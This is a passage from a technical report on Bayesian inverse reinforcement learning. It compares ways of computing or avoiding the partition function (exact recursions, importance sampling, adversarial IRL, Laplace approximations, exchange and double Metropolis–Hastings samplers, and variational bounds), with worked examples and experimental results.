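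Ziebart and colleagues began by imagining that every random outcome is settled in advance. For each way of settling the outcomes they used the ordinary maximum-entropy model, and then they averaged. In effect, this driver knows where the barrier will be. Because the average is generally intractable, they assumed that the partition function is the same for every set of outcomes, which gives

p(τ | θ) ≈ exp(β R(τ, θ)) · Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(θ)

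where the product contains the probability of each transition along the trajectory. In the example this assumption is badly wrong, as the partition function is more than 50 times larger when the barrier is up. At β = 1, the models make very different predictions:

| Model | Probability of taking the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 2008 model before the approximation | 49% |
| 2008 model with the approximation | 96% |
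| Maximum causal entropy | 5% |

The recursion for the approximate model shows where the 96% comes from. With random transitions it becomes

Q(s, a) = β r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. Exponentiating gives the best outcome most of the weight, so the shortcut gets a value of −1.7 instead of −8. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking, since one very good outcome can outweigh likely and terrible ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the error as an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics. In the example, the approximate model implies that when this driver takes the shortcut, the barrier is up more than 99.999% of the time.

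Because of this error, the approximate model assigns a very low probability to a driver sensibly staying on the ring road. Observing that choice therefore shifts the posterior towards reward weights that make the shortcut look worse than it is, such as a strong dislike of level crossings.

Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by changing which entropy it maximises. Causal entropy is the expected sum, over the steps of a trajectory, of the entropy of the agent's choice given what it knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a trajectory equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising ordinary entropy favours actions with uncertain results. If the transitions are deterministic, the extra term is zero and the two methods agree. Maximising causal entropy gives the recursion

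Q(s, a) = β r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

which uses the plain average and values the shortcut at −8. Levine obtains the same rule by fitting a distribution over trajectories while holding the transition probabilities at their true values.

The likelihood of a demonstration also changes. Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a trajectory, and leaving out the transition probabilities, which do not depend on θ, gives

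log p(τ | θ) = β R(τ, θ) − V(s₀) − Σ ( V(s′) − E[V(s′)] )

Here V(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state, and each term in the sum measures how lucky one transition was. A driver who takes the shortcut and finds the barrier up earns −1, including 7 points from good luck. The soft value of the start is −4.95, so the log-likelihood is −1 + 4.95 − 7 = −3.05, a probability of 5%. If the barrier is down, the luck is −7 and the probability is again 5%, as it should be, because the driver made the same choice. The luck terms depend on θ, so they have to stay in the posterior, but the backward pass already supplies them.

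The two models also handle discounting differently. In the trajectory model, discounting shrinks later rewards but leaves β unchanged, so the demonstrator's choices become more random as the trajectory goes on. The usual causal version also discounts the entropy, so the demonstrator is as careful late in the task as at the start.

### An exact algorithm for the trajectory model

Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for the 2008 trajectory model only approximate its expected features, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their counterexample is an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm's forward pass uses the environment's transition probabilities, so it computes equal visit frequencies for all states, even though the trajectory model gives more weight to trajectories through high-reward states.

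The exact algorithm finds Z(θ) with a forward pass. For each state and each length, it computes the total weight of all trajectories of that length that end there, using the totals for trajectories one step shorter. Adding these totals over all states and all lengths up to a maximum L gives Z(θ). A backward pass then supplies the gradient. With |S| states and |A| actions, the basic version takes time proportional to |S|²|A|L². Adding a dummy state with zero reward, which a trajectory can enter at any point and never leaves, makes all trajectories the same length and reduces L² to L. This made the algorithm about 10 times faster on a small test problem and about 100 times faster on a larger one.

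They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice where moves often go in the wrong direction. With 50 demonstrations, they measured how much value an agent loses by following the learned reward, summed over all the starting states. The average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a 2010 version. Even with more demonstrations, the exact algorithm's loss did not fall to zero. They traced this to the demonstrator, who reached the goal only about 82% of the time despite acting optimally. When they kept only the successful attempts, the loss did fall to zero, as one would expect from a model that treats good luck as part of the agent's choice. Computing the trajectory model exactly therefore does not remove its bias.

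On taxi trips in Porto, where the transitions are deterministic and this bias does not arise, the exact algorithm handled a network of 292,604 road segments and 594,933 turns. This was feasible because each segment leads to only about two others, so one pass over 400 steps needs roughly 240 million updates. The formula above for the amount of computation gives a prohibitively large number because it allows for every state leading to every other. Training took about 8 hours on a 24-core workstation. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always picks the shortest path, while the 2008 algorithm did much worse than that rule. The 2008 algorithm's result is surprising because Ziebart and colleagues' model predicted trips in Pittsburgh well. Their model may have done better because they summed only over reasonably good routes, which limited the influence of long detours.

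### What makes exact computation impractical

All these recursions need the transition probabilities and lists of states and actions, but continuous problems have no such lists. If a robot arm has 7 joints and moves for 50 steps, Z(θ) is an integral over 350 dimensions. The backward recursion breaks this into 50 rounds of 7-dimensional integrals, but each round needs an integral for every possible position of the arm. With just ten positions per joint, there are 10⁷ states and 10⁷ possible next positions, so the whole pass takes 5 × 10¹⁵ updates. Tracking the speed of each joint as well would raise the number of states to 10¹⁴. Problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards are an exception, because every integral is then Gaussian and has a formula.

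Discrete problems can also have too many states for Z(θ) to be computed exactly. Twenty on/off switches have over a million combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them first, and any errors carry over into Z(θ).

A backward pass that is fast enough for finding the single best θ may be too slow for computing a posterior. Finding the best θ takes one pass per gradient step, whereas a posterior needs Z(θ) at every θ the algorithm evaluates. The 10,000-point grid from the first section would need 64 million updates for the small robot, which is easy. If a pass over a city's roads took ten seconds, the same grid would take 28 hours. Each destination also needs its own pass, which covers every trip there because it gives the soft value of every starting point. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers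 had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, while methods that learn a single reward had been applied to simulated robots with continuous movements.

Interpolation can save some of this work. *IID Sampling from Doubly Intractable Distributions* (Bhattacharya, 2021) estimates the logarithm of the normalising constant at 100 parameter values, or 500 for a model with 100 parameters, and fits a smooth function (a Gaussian process) to predict it elsewhere. The test problems were spatial and statistical models, so they do not show how well this would work for rewards. One could interpolate exact values of log Z(θ) from the backward pass in the same way, but any interpolation error would enter the posterior.

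### Why Z(θ) does not cancel in MCMC

An MCMC sampler that proposes moving from θ to θ′, with a proposal rule that is equally likely to suggest the reverse move, accepts with probability min(1, A), where

A = [p(θ′) / p(θ)] · exp( β Σₖ [R(τₖ, θ′) − R(τₖ, θ)] ) · [Z(θ) / Z(θ′)]^K

The evidence cancels, as the first section explained, but the ratio of the two partition functions remains, raised to the power K. The sampler must therefore compute a new partition function at every step. Bhattacharya doubts that any existing method for doubly intractable posteriors is reliable in high dimensions. Auxiliary-variable MCMC, covered in the next section, makes the partition functions cancel by simulating artificial data.

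An approximation to Z(θ) therefore has to be very accurate. If every estimate of log Z is too high by the same amount, the error cancels. But suppose an approximation gets the *difference* between log Z(θ) and log Z(θ′) wrong by 0.1. The error in the posterior odds grows exponentially with the number of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations, K | Factor by which the odds are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
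| 10 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 148 |
| 100 | 22,000 |

To keep the odds within 10% with 50 demonstrations, the difference has to be accurate to about 0.002. If each demonstration has its own partition function and the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, so a typical error of 0.1 in each of 50 terms changes the odds by a factor of about 2.

More demonstrations do not correct a systematic error in the estimated slope of log Z(θ). Suppose the reward has one weight with a flat prior, log Z(θ) has a second derivative of 1, and its estimated slope is off by 0.1. The posterior's peak then shifts by 0.1 regardless of the number of demonstrations, K. Its standard deviation is 1/√K, which falls from 0.14 with 50 demonstrations to 0.05 with 400. Under a normal approximation, a 95% interval would contain the true weight about 89% of the time with 50 demonstrations but only about 48% with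 400.

### Normalising over actions instead of trajectories

Ramachandran and Amir use a likelihood with a much smaller sum. It treats each demonstrated action as a separate choice:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a, θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b, θ))

Q* is the optimal Q-value, the expected discounted return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. The sum runs over the actions available in one state, so it has five terms for the robot on the grid. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these action probabilities and the transition probabilities, which again drop out. This likelihood also avoids the problem with lucky outcomes, since Q* averages over the possible outcomes.

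However, it describes a slightly different demonstrator, who chooses with some randomness now but plans as if all later choices will be optimal. This causes the uneven probabilities in Ziebart and colleagues' three-path example, where the shared first step and the separate path have equal optimal Q-values. With soft values, the shared step is worth log 2 more because it leads to two good paths, so each full path has probability one third.

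The small sum still depends on θ, so it has to stay in the MCMC acceptance ratio. The posterior formula in Ramachandran and Amir's paper absorbs it into a constant. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) writes the sum out in full and samples from the posterior with MCMC, including on 8 × 8 grids with 48 features.

Every new θ also still requires planning, because it has its own optimal Q-values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that soft value iteration converges at the same rate as ordinary value iteration, so switching from soft to optimal values saves little computation. On the 8 × 8 grid, reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 rounds, or about 21,000 updates, with a discount factor of 0.9, and nearly 700 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99.

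Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this cost by reusing earlier work. It starts from a random reward, finds the optimal policy, and then repeats the following steps:

1. It proposes a neighbouring reward on a fine grid of possible rewards.
2. It computes the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward. This is fairly cheap because, for a fixed policy, they are a linear function of the rewards.
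3. If some action now beats the policy's choice in any state, the policy is no longer optimal. The sampler then updates it, which usually takes only a few rounds of planning because the new optimal policy is similar to the old one.
4. It accepts or rejects the new reward using the ratio of posterior densities.

The paper proves that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states, N. But the proof requires every reward to be no larger than about 1/N, and the bound omits a constant of roughly exp(4β/(1 − γ)) when the limit is exactly 1/N. At β = 1 and γ = 0.9, that constant is more than 10¹⁷. Rescaling the rewards to meet the limit leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the paper argues that the limit is harmless. But rescaling also makes the demonstrator's choices more random unless β increases to compensate, and a larger β makes the constant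 larger still. The theorem is therefore little help in deciding how long to run the sampler in practice.

Small steps also limit how quickly PolicyWalk can explore, while larger steps change the optimal policy more and need more planning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this trade-off by sampling Q-values and computing the reward from them, which takes much less computation at each step.

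## Estimating the partition function by sampling, or cancelling it

A backward pass can't go through every state of a robot arm that moves continuously, but a computer can still generate individual trajectories and score them. Some methods estimate Z(θ) from a sample of trajectories. Others use only the best trajectory and those near it, or simulate trajectories so that Z(θ) cancels inside an MCMC sampler. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in which rewards they wrongly favour when they fail.

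### Uniform sampling

The simplest estimate draws N trajectories uniformly at random and averages their exponentiated rewards:

Ẑ(θ) = (1/N) Σ exp(β R(τⱼ, θ))

This estimates Z(θ) divided by the number (or volume) of possible trajectories, a constant that cancels from the posterior. It needs no planning, and the same N trajectories serve for every θ. If the reward is linear, an analyst can simulate them once, store their features, and then evaluate Ẑ at thousands of values of θ with little extra computation.

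The trouble is that good trajectories are usually rare. Take the task from the previous section with 20 yes-or-no choices, each worth a reward of 2 at β = 1. The trajectories that contribute most to Z say yes 17 or 18 times, but only about one uniform draw in 780 has 17 or more. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

N_eff = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the amount that trajectory j adds to the sum, here exp(β R(τⱼ, θ)). It equals N when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single trajectory dominates. In this task it takes about 9,400 uniform draws to get one effective draw. With 40 choices it takes about 88 million, while the exact recursion would need only 40 small sums.

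### Why the posterior drifts towards poorly sampled rewards

Ẑ is correct on average, but the posterior contains its logarithm. Because the logarithm rises more and more slowly, an underestimate of Z lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it, and so log Ẑ is too low on average. For large samples the bias is roughly

average of log Ẑ(θ) − log Z(θ) ≈ −½ (1/N_eff − 1/N)

Here log Z(θ) is shifted by the constant that cancels. The bias is worst for rewards whose best trajectories are rare in the sample. If Ẑ is too low, the demonstration looks more probable than it is, and the posterior moves towards those rewards.

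In the four-trajectory example, where the demonstrator chose A, estimating log Z from ten uniform draws gives an average bias of −0.03 under θ₁ and −0.09 under θ₂. Most samples cause little error, but about one in 18 omits C, which supplies more than three quarters of Z(θ₂). If the sample contains A, B and D once each, log Ẑ is too low by 0.29 under θ₁ and by 1.21 under θ₂. The posterior for θ₁ then falls from 0.81 to 0.63.

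A low effective sample size is the usual sign of a poor estimate, but a high one does not prove that the estimate is good, because it reflects only the trajectories in the sample. When C is missing, the effective sample size is 2.3 out of 3 under θ₂ and 1.6 out of 3 under θ₁, even though the estimate under θ₂ has the larger error. For discrete trajectories, a planner offers a better check, because Z(θ) can never be smaller than the exponentiated reward of any single trajectory. Here the three draws give an estimate of about 21 for Z(θ₂), but planning for θ₂ would find C, which alone contributes 54.6.

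Sampling also introduces random error in log Ẑ, typically about 1/√N_eff, which the posterior multiplies by the number of demonstrations, K. With 50 demonstrations, keeping the total error near 0.1 takes about 250,000 effective draws. Using the same trajectories for every θ helps because similar rewards then have similar errors, which partly cancel. This does not help when a trajectory matters for one reward but not another.

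### Sampling from a learned policy

Importance sampling draws trajectories from a distribution q(τ) that favours good ones, and divides by q to correct for having favoured them:

Ẑ(θ) = (1/N) Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(β R(τⱼ, θ)) / q(τⱼ)

The ideal q is the maximum-entropy model. Every weight would then equal Z(θ), so a single draw would be enough. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, Shkurti notes that the ideal q changes whenever θ changes, but that earlier methods such as relative-entropy IRL kept q fixed. Shkurti also warns that one weight may dominate when q is a poor match in high dimensions.

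Guided cost learning, as Finn and colleagues describe it, trains q along with the reward. It repeats three steps:

1. It draws trajectories from the current policy and computes their weights.
2. It adjusts θ by comparing the demonstrations with the weighted average of the sampled trajectories. For a linear reward, the gradient is again demonstrated features minus expected features, with the weighted average standing in for the expectation.
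3. It retrains the policy to earn a high reward under the new θ while staying as random as possible, which moves q towards the maximum-entropy model.

Nothing in these steps requires a list of states, and the reward can be a neural network. If transitions are random and unknown, their probabilities appear in both q and the trajectory model, so they cancel from the weights. (The trajectory model's optimism about lucky outcomes remains.)

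The estimate can be badly wrong if the policy misses trajectories with high rewards. Suppose the demonstration earns more than every sampled trajectory. Scaling up the reward then increases the estimated likelihood without limit, and the estimated probability of the demonstration can exceed one. To fix this, Finn and colleagues add the demonstrations to the sample. Half the trajectories then come from the demonstrator and half from the policy, and the denominator of each weight becomes ½p̃(τ) + ½q(τ), where p̃(τ) is a rough estimate of how likely the demonstrator was to produce τ.

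This makes sense for finding one good reward, because the demonstrations are good trajectories under the reward the method is moving towards. Computing a posterior also requires Z for the rewards it should reject, and those may favour trajectories that nobody demonstrated. In the four-trajectory example, adding the demonstration A to the sample does not help find C.

The task with 20 choices shows that a learned policy can fit only a narrow range of rewards. Suppose the policy says yes to each choice with probability 0.8, close to the ideal 0.88 when each yes is worth 2. The table compares this policy with uniform sampling for three candidate rewards.

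| Reward for each yes | Uniform draws per effective draw | Policy draws per effective draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,400 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 7,500 |
| −2 | 9,400 | 650 billion |

A policy trained for one θ gives excellent estimates of Z(θ) near that value but misleading ones far from it. An analyst who wants a posterior must therefore retrain the policy at many values of θ, or combine draws from policies trained for several different rewards. Bhattacharya considers that repeating importance sampling at every MCMC step takes too much computation, which motivates interpolating log Z(θ) between a few values. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, tested this kind of interpolation on a one-parameter model of coloured grids. Estimates at 20 parameter values were enough to pass their accuracy check, and the whole run took 2.4 minutes. A reward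 with many weights would need estimates at far more values.

### The adversarial form

Finn and colleagues prove that guided cost learning is equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces examples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Here the policy is the generator, the demonstrations are the real data, and the discriminator gives the probability that a trajectory is a demonstration:

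D(τ) = [exp(β R(τ, θ)) / Z] / [exp(β R(τ, θ)) / Z + q(τ)]

Taking the log-odds gives β R(τ, θ) − log Z − log q(τ), so log Z is the intercept of a classifier, which training can fit like any other parameter. Finn and colleagues show that the intercept that minimizes classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate from the half-and-half mixture, and that the gradient for θ then matches that of maximum-entropy IRL. Adversarial training therefore has the same gaps in coverage as importance sampling. It also learns Z only for the current θ, whereas computing a posterior requires comparing Z across values of θ.

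Later versions work with single actions. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a discriminator of the form exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)], where π is the policy. This formula has no Z because at the optimum exp(f) is the demonstrator's action probability, which is already normalised. Adversarial IRL recovers the reward from f by writing f as g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the reward and h acts as the soft value. This is the potential shaping from the first section, so g is correct only under further assumptions about the reward and the environment. Yu and colleagues note that an ordinary discriminator would not work, because it converges to 0.5 everywhere once the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, and then contains no information about the reward.

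Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) simplify the estimate further in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* so that they can update the reward after each new demonstration, which is awkward when the loss contains the logarithm of a sum. They replace the logarithm of the average weight with the average of the logarithms plus a constant, and prove that this gives an upper bound on the loss if the rewards and sampling densities are bounded. Minimising the bound only requires increasing the demonstration's reward relative to that of a trajectory from the current policy.

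They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with one expert trajectory each and 12 random seeds. The scores below cover four of the tasks. Each score is the average reward over all of training, scaled by the expert's reward.

| Task | Recursive method | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| MountainCar | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.69 |

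Averaging scores over training favours methods that learn quickly, and every method had to use the planner that suited the new method. The scores also measure behaviour, so they show little about whether the learned reward is right. The simplified loss doesn't lead to a posterior either. For a linear reward and a fixed sample, the loss is linear in θ, so it has no peak or curvature from which to estimate uncertainty. The algorithm keeps a matrix that looks like the covariance in a Kalman filter, but Ghanem and colleagues use it as an adaptive step size.

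### The best trajectory and its surroundings

If the demonstrator is nearly optimal, it may be better to run a planner than to sample trajectories. The maximum method finds the best trajectory for each θ and uses exp(β max R) in place of Z(θ). An earlier section described Hoegerman and Losey's proof that this does at least as well as a finite random sample as β goes to infinity. They also compared the two methods in their cup example, repeating the estimate 100 times with 10 random trajectories each time. Sampling was more accurate at low β and the maximum at high β. The crossover point depends on the task, and they found no general rule for it.

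Their limit needs a further qualification for continuous trajectories, because the proof treats the integral as a finite sum. In the cup example, the horizontal reward falls five times as steeply from its peak as the vertical one, so its range of nearly optimal angles is five times narrower. This makes its Z five times smaller at large β, a factor that is lost when the maximum replaces Z. When the cup is held at 15 degrees from horizontal, the two rewards are equally far below their peaks. The exact posterior probability that the person wants the cup horizontal then tends to 0.83 as β grows, but the maximum gives 0.50 at every β. For other angles the error disappears as β grows, because the difference in reward eventually outweighs the factor of five.

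The Laplace approximation accounts for the width of the peak. It replaces the reward near the best trajectory τ* with a quadratic function, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one:

log Z(θ) ≈ β R(τ*, θ) + (d/2) log(2π/β) − ½ log det(−H)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the trajectory, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at τ*. The middle term is the same for every θ and cancels. The last term is smaller for sharper peaks. If H does not depend on θ, this term also cancels, and using the maximum alone is as good as using the Laplace approximation. The formula assumes a smooth peak inside the allowed range, so it does not apply to the cup, where the best angles are at the two ends.

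Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) avoids planning altogether by expanding the reward around the demonstration instead of the best trajectory. Since the demonstration is not exactly at a peak, the reward there also has a gradient, g. Doing the Gaussian integral gives

log p(τ | θ) ≈ ½ β gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) + constant

The reward of the demonstration has cancelled. The first term is zero if the demonstration is at a peak of the reward and negative if it is on a slope, so it penalises rewards that the demonstrator could have increased with a small change. The second term favours rewards that small changes would have lowered sharply. The Gaussian integral is finite only if H is negative definite, meaning that the reward curves downwards in every direction.

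This assumes that the demonstrator improved the trajectory locally, without searching for a completely different one, which is often a fair description of people. It becomes a problem if the demonstrator did compare distant alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. As with missing C, the approximation leaves those alternatives out of Z, so it favours rewards under which they would have been much better than the demonstration.

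In *Diversity in Action*, Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020) extend the local method to two interacting road users with different rewards. They also mention an earlier approach that represents the whole distribution of trajectories by the observed ones. This takes very little computation, but with a single demonstration the numerator and denominator of the likelihood are identical, so the likelihood is 1 for every θ and the posterior equals the prior.

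### Making the partition function cancel

All these methods put an approximation of Z(θ) into the posterior. The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues avoids this by adding one simulation to each MCMC step. For a single demonstration τ it works as follows:

1. Propose a new value θ′, using a rule that is equally likely to suggest the reverse move.
2. Simulate a trajectory w from the maximum-entropy model with reward parameters θ′.
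3. Accept θ′ with probability min(1, a), where

a = [p(θ′) / p(θ)] · exp(β[R(τ, θ′) − R(τ, θ)]) · exp(β[R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′)])

The last factor replaces Z(θ)/Z(θ′) in the ordinary acceptance ratio. To see why, average it over w, which has probability exp(βR(w, θ′))/Z(θ′):

Σ [exp(β R(w, θ′)) / Z(θ′)] · exp(β[R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′)]) = Σ exp(β R(w, θ)) / Z(θ′) = Z(θ) / Z(θ′)

So the factor is an unbiased estimate of the ratio from one draw. That alone would not make the algorithm exact, because putting a noisy estimate into an acceptance rule usually changes the distribution that the sampler converges to. The proof needs detailed balance, which means that in the long run the sampler moves from θ to θ′ as often as it moves back. The rate of moves from θ to θ′ through a particular w is proportional to the posterior at θ, times the probability of simulating w at θ′, times the acceptance probability.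 Multiplying these together gives

min{ p(θ) exp(β[R(τ, θ) + R(w, θ′)]), p(θ′) exp(β[R(τ, θ′) + R(w, θ)]) } / [Z(θ) Z(θ′)]

Swapping θ and θ′ leaves this expression unchanged, so the two rates are equal for every w. Both partition functions are in the denominator in both directions, so they cancel and the computer never has to evaluate them. Murray and colleagues describe the step as an exchange of datasets, in which the new parameters are paired with the real data and the old parameters with the simulated data. The exchange is likely to be accepted if the old parameters explain the simulated data well.

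Noise in the single draw causes some rejections that an exact calculation would avoid. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) notes that the resulting chains may explore the posterior slowly. Murray and colleagues reduce the noise with bridging, which changes the simulated data in small steps to make it more plausible under the old parameters before the exchange. In their test on a 10 × 30 grid of magnetic spins, one bridging step was worth the extra computation, but further steps were not.

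### One simulated trajectory for each demonstration

With K demonstrations, the acceptance ratio contains [Z(θ)/Z(θ′)]^K. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2025) state in *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* that the exchange algorithm then needs K independent simulations, one for each observation. Hoegerman and Losey's version for separate demonstrations simulates one trajectory and counts it K times. The partition functions still cancel algebraically, but the rule is exact only for K = 1, because it estimates the Kth power of the ratio by raising a single noisy estimate to the Kth power, which gives a value that is too high on average.

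The four-trajectory example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every demonstration is A, and the sampler always proposes switching to the other candidate.

| Demonstrations of A | Exact posterior for θ₁ | One trajectory counted K times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10 | above 0.999999 | 0.89 |

However many demonstrations there are, the faulty rule never gives θ₁ a probability above 0.894. The sampler leaves θ₁ whenever the trajectory simulated at θ₂ lacks the second feature, which has a 12% chance regardless of K. With K separate simulations, nearly all of them would have to lack the feature. The error shrinks if each proposal changes θ only slightly. Hoegerman and Losey propose nearby values, so with three demonstrations the error may have been small. The simple correction is to simulate K trajectories and add up their rewards. If the demonstrations have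 different starting points, each simulated trajectory should begin where its demonstration did.

### When exact simulation is impossible

The exchange algorithm also requires an exact draw from the maximum-entropy model at θ′. A backward pass, where possible, supplies one, but it also computes Z(θ′), so the exchange algorithm is no longer needed. For continuous trajectories, double Metropolis–Hastings replaces the exact draw with a second, inner MCMC chain. In Hoegerman and Losey's version, the inner chain starts from a demonstration, repeatedly proposes small changes, and accepts or rejects each one according to the reward under θ′. Z(θ′) cancels from each acceptance ratio because θ′ stays fixed.

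If the inner chain is too short, the sampler tends to underweight the evidence from the demonstration. In the extreme case of one demonstration and no inner steps, *w* is the demonstration itself, so the reward terms in *a* cancel and the sampler returns the prior. A chain that cannot cross from one side of an obstacle to the other misses the same alternatives as the local Laplace approximation.

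Haran and colleagues say that double Metropolis–Hastings is not guaranteed to be accurate unless the inner and outer chains are both very long, and that standard MCMC diagnostics cannot detect the error. They recommend a test based on the gradient of the log posterior. For draws from the true posterior, the squared gradient and the second derivative add up to zero on average, so a clearly non-zero average means the draws come from a different distribution. By this test, 80 inner updates were too few and 100 were enough on a 30 × 30 grid of coloured cells. Those figures do not carry over to robot trajectories, but an analyst could use the same test to choose the length of the inner chain.

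An exact alternative needs no draw from the model. An MCMC sampler still converges to the true posterior if it uses a positive, unbiased estimate of the likelihood, which here requires an unbiased estimate of 1/Z(θ)^K. Inverting Ẑ does not work, because 1/Ẑ is too high on average. Instead, the method writes 1/Z^K as an infinite series in powers of (1 − νZ), where ν is a tuning constant that keeps the series convergent. It stops the series at a random point, gives later terms extra weight to make up for the times it stops before reaching them, and uses independent estimates of Z in each term. Haran and colleagues consider this computationally demanding. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation for networks of interacting variables by drawing from a version of the model with all the interactions removed. Doing the same for rewards would require a similarly simple model that stayed close to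 the demonstrator's behaviour.

### How the methods compare in experiments

Hoegerman and Losey tested four methods on simulated robot tasks: ignoring Z, uniform sampling, the maximum, and double Metropolis–Hastings. The robot had to push a box, close a door or pour coffee, and each reward had two features. For each task, 100 simulated people with randomly chosen weights gave three demonstrations each, drawn from the maximum-entropy model. The researchers used β = 5 for noisy people and β = 25 for consistent ones, because in preliminary runs behaviour was almost random below 5 and always optimal above 25. They measured the distance between the true weights and the posterior mean.

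Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest average error in all three tasks at both values of β, and ignoring Z had the highest. In the paper's detailed tests for the box task at β = 5, double Metropolis–Hastings beat ignoring Z with t(99) = 7.8 (p < 0.001), sampling with t(99) = 3.0 (p < 0.05) and the maximum with t(99) = 3.7 (p < 0.001). With 100 paired comparisons, these correspond to average improvements of 0.78, 0.30 and 0.37 standard deviations of the difference. Accounting for Z therefore mattered more than the choice of method. In the cup example, double Metropolis–Hastings took only 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of iterations.

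These results support using the method to estimate the weights. They do not show that its posterior has the right width, because the researchers measured only the error of the mean. Counting one trajectory three times could distort the width without moving the mean much. The simulated people also chose according to the model the robot assumed, which real people may not do.

In the second experiment, 10 people physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks, with three or four features each. Participants taught three different sets of weights per task, and they first watched the motion they were supposed to teach, so the researchers knew the true weights. The researchers compared a method that treats each correction as a separate choice with one that treats the whole sequence as a single choice, so that Z becomes an integral over sequences. The sequence method also penalizes large changes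 between consecutive corrections. It gave lower errors, with F(1, 29) = 10.1. The paper reports p < 0.001, but that F value corresponds to a p-value between 0.001 and 0.005.

When the robot treated the corrections as a sequence, double Metropolis–Hastings had lower errors than each of the other methods, and the robot's resulting motion lost less reward (p < 0.001 for both). Here the simulated data are a whole sequence of corrections, as the exchange algorithm requires, so one trajectory is not counted several times. The study had only 10 participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, and the ranking may not hold for other people or for tasks with many more features.

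## Fitting a variational posterior when the likelihood contains the partition function

Variational inference fits a simple distribution q(θ), usually a Gaussian, to the posterior. The objective still contains the partition function, and the usual way of approximating it undermines an attractive feature of variational inference, the guarantee that the objective is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

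### The objective still contains log Z

Taking the KL divergence from q to the posterior, substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

log p(τ₁, …, τ_K) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO(q) = β Σₖ E_q[R(τₖ, θ)] − K E_q[log Z(θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is the average over θ drawn from q. The log evidence on the left is the same for every q, so any increase in the ELBO reduces the divergence by the same amount. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO is never above the log evidence, which is why its full name is the evidence lower bound.

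For a linear reward, the first term of the ELBO depends only on the mean of q, and the last has a simple formula when q and the prior are Gaussian. The middle term, the average of log Z, is the hard one to compute.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A task has two possible trajectories, one with a certain feature and one without it, and θ is the weight on the feature. With β = 1, log Z(θ) is log(1 + e^θ). Eight of K = 10 demonstrations have the feature, and the prior is a standard normal distribution. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

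8θ − 10 log(1 + e^θ) − θ²/2

which peaks at 0.90. The Gaussian that maximises the ELBO has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.58, while the true posterior has 0.94 and 0.59. The Gaussian family is therefore adequate here, and any serious error must come from the treatment of log Z. The log evidence is −6.16.

### Any policy gives a lower bound on log Z

A second optimisation can take the place of log Z. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Undirected Graphical Models*, give the standard form, which for trajectories is

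log Z(θ) = max over π of { β E_π[R(τ, θ)] + H(π) }

Here π is any probability distribution over trajectories, and H(π) is its entropy, the average of −log π(τ). To see why this holds, substitute βR(τ, θ) = log p(τ | θ) + log Z(θ) into the bracket. The result is

β E_π[R(τ, θ)] + H(π) = log Z(θ) − KL(π ‖ p(· | θ))

so the bracket never exceeds log Z(θ), and equals it when π is the maximum-entropy model itself. An analyst can therefore run any policy, average its reward, add its entropy and get a lower bound. Guided cost learning maximises this same quantity when it retrains its policy. With random transitions, causal entropy takes the place of H(π), and the maximum over the agent's policies is the soft value of the starting state.

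Two extreme choices of π reproduce reference values used earlier in the report. A uniform distribution over N trajectories has entropy log N, so the bound is log N plus β times the average reward. A distribution that always picks one trajectory has zero entropy, so its best bound is β times the maximum reward. In the four-trajectory example, the bounds compare with the exact values as follows.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ |
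|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 2.39 | 3.39 |
| Best single trajectory | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Exact log Z | 2.82 | 4.25 |

The uniform distribution does better for θ₁, where two trajectories tie for best, and the single trajectory does better for θ₂, where C is clearly the best.

### Why the lower bound pushes the wrong way

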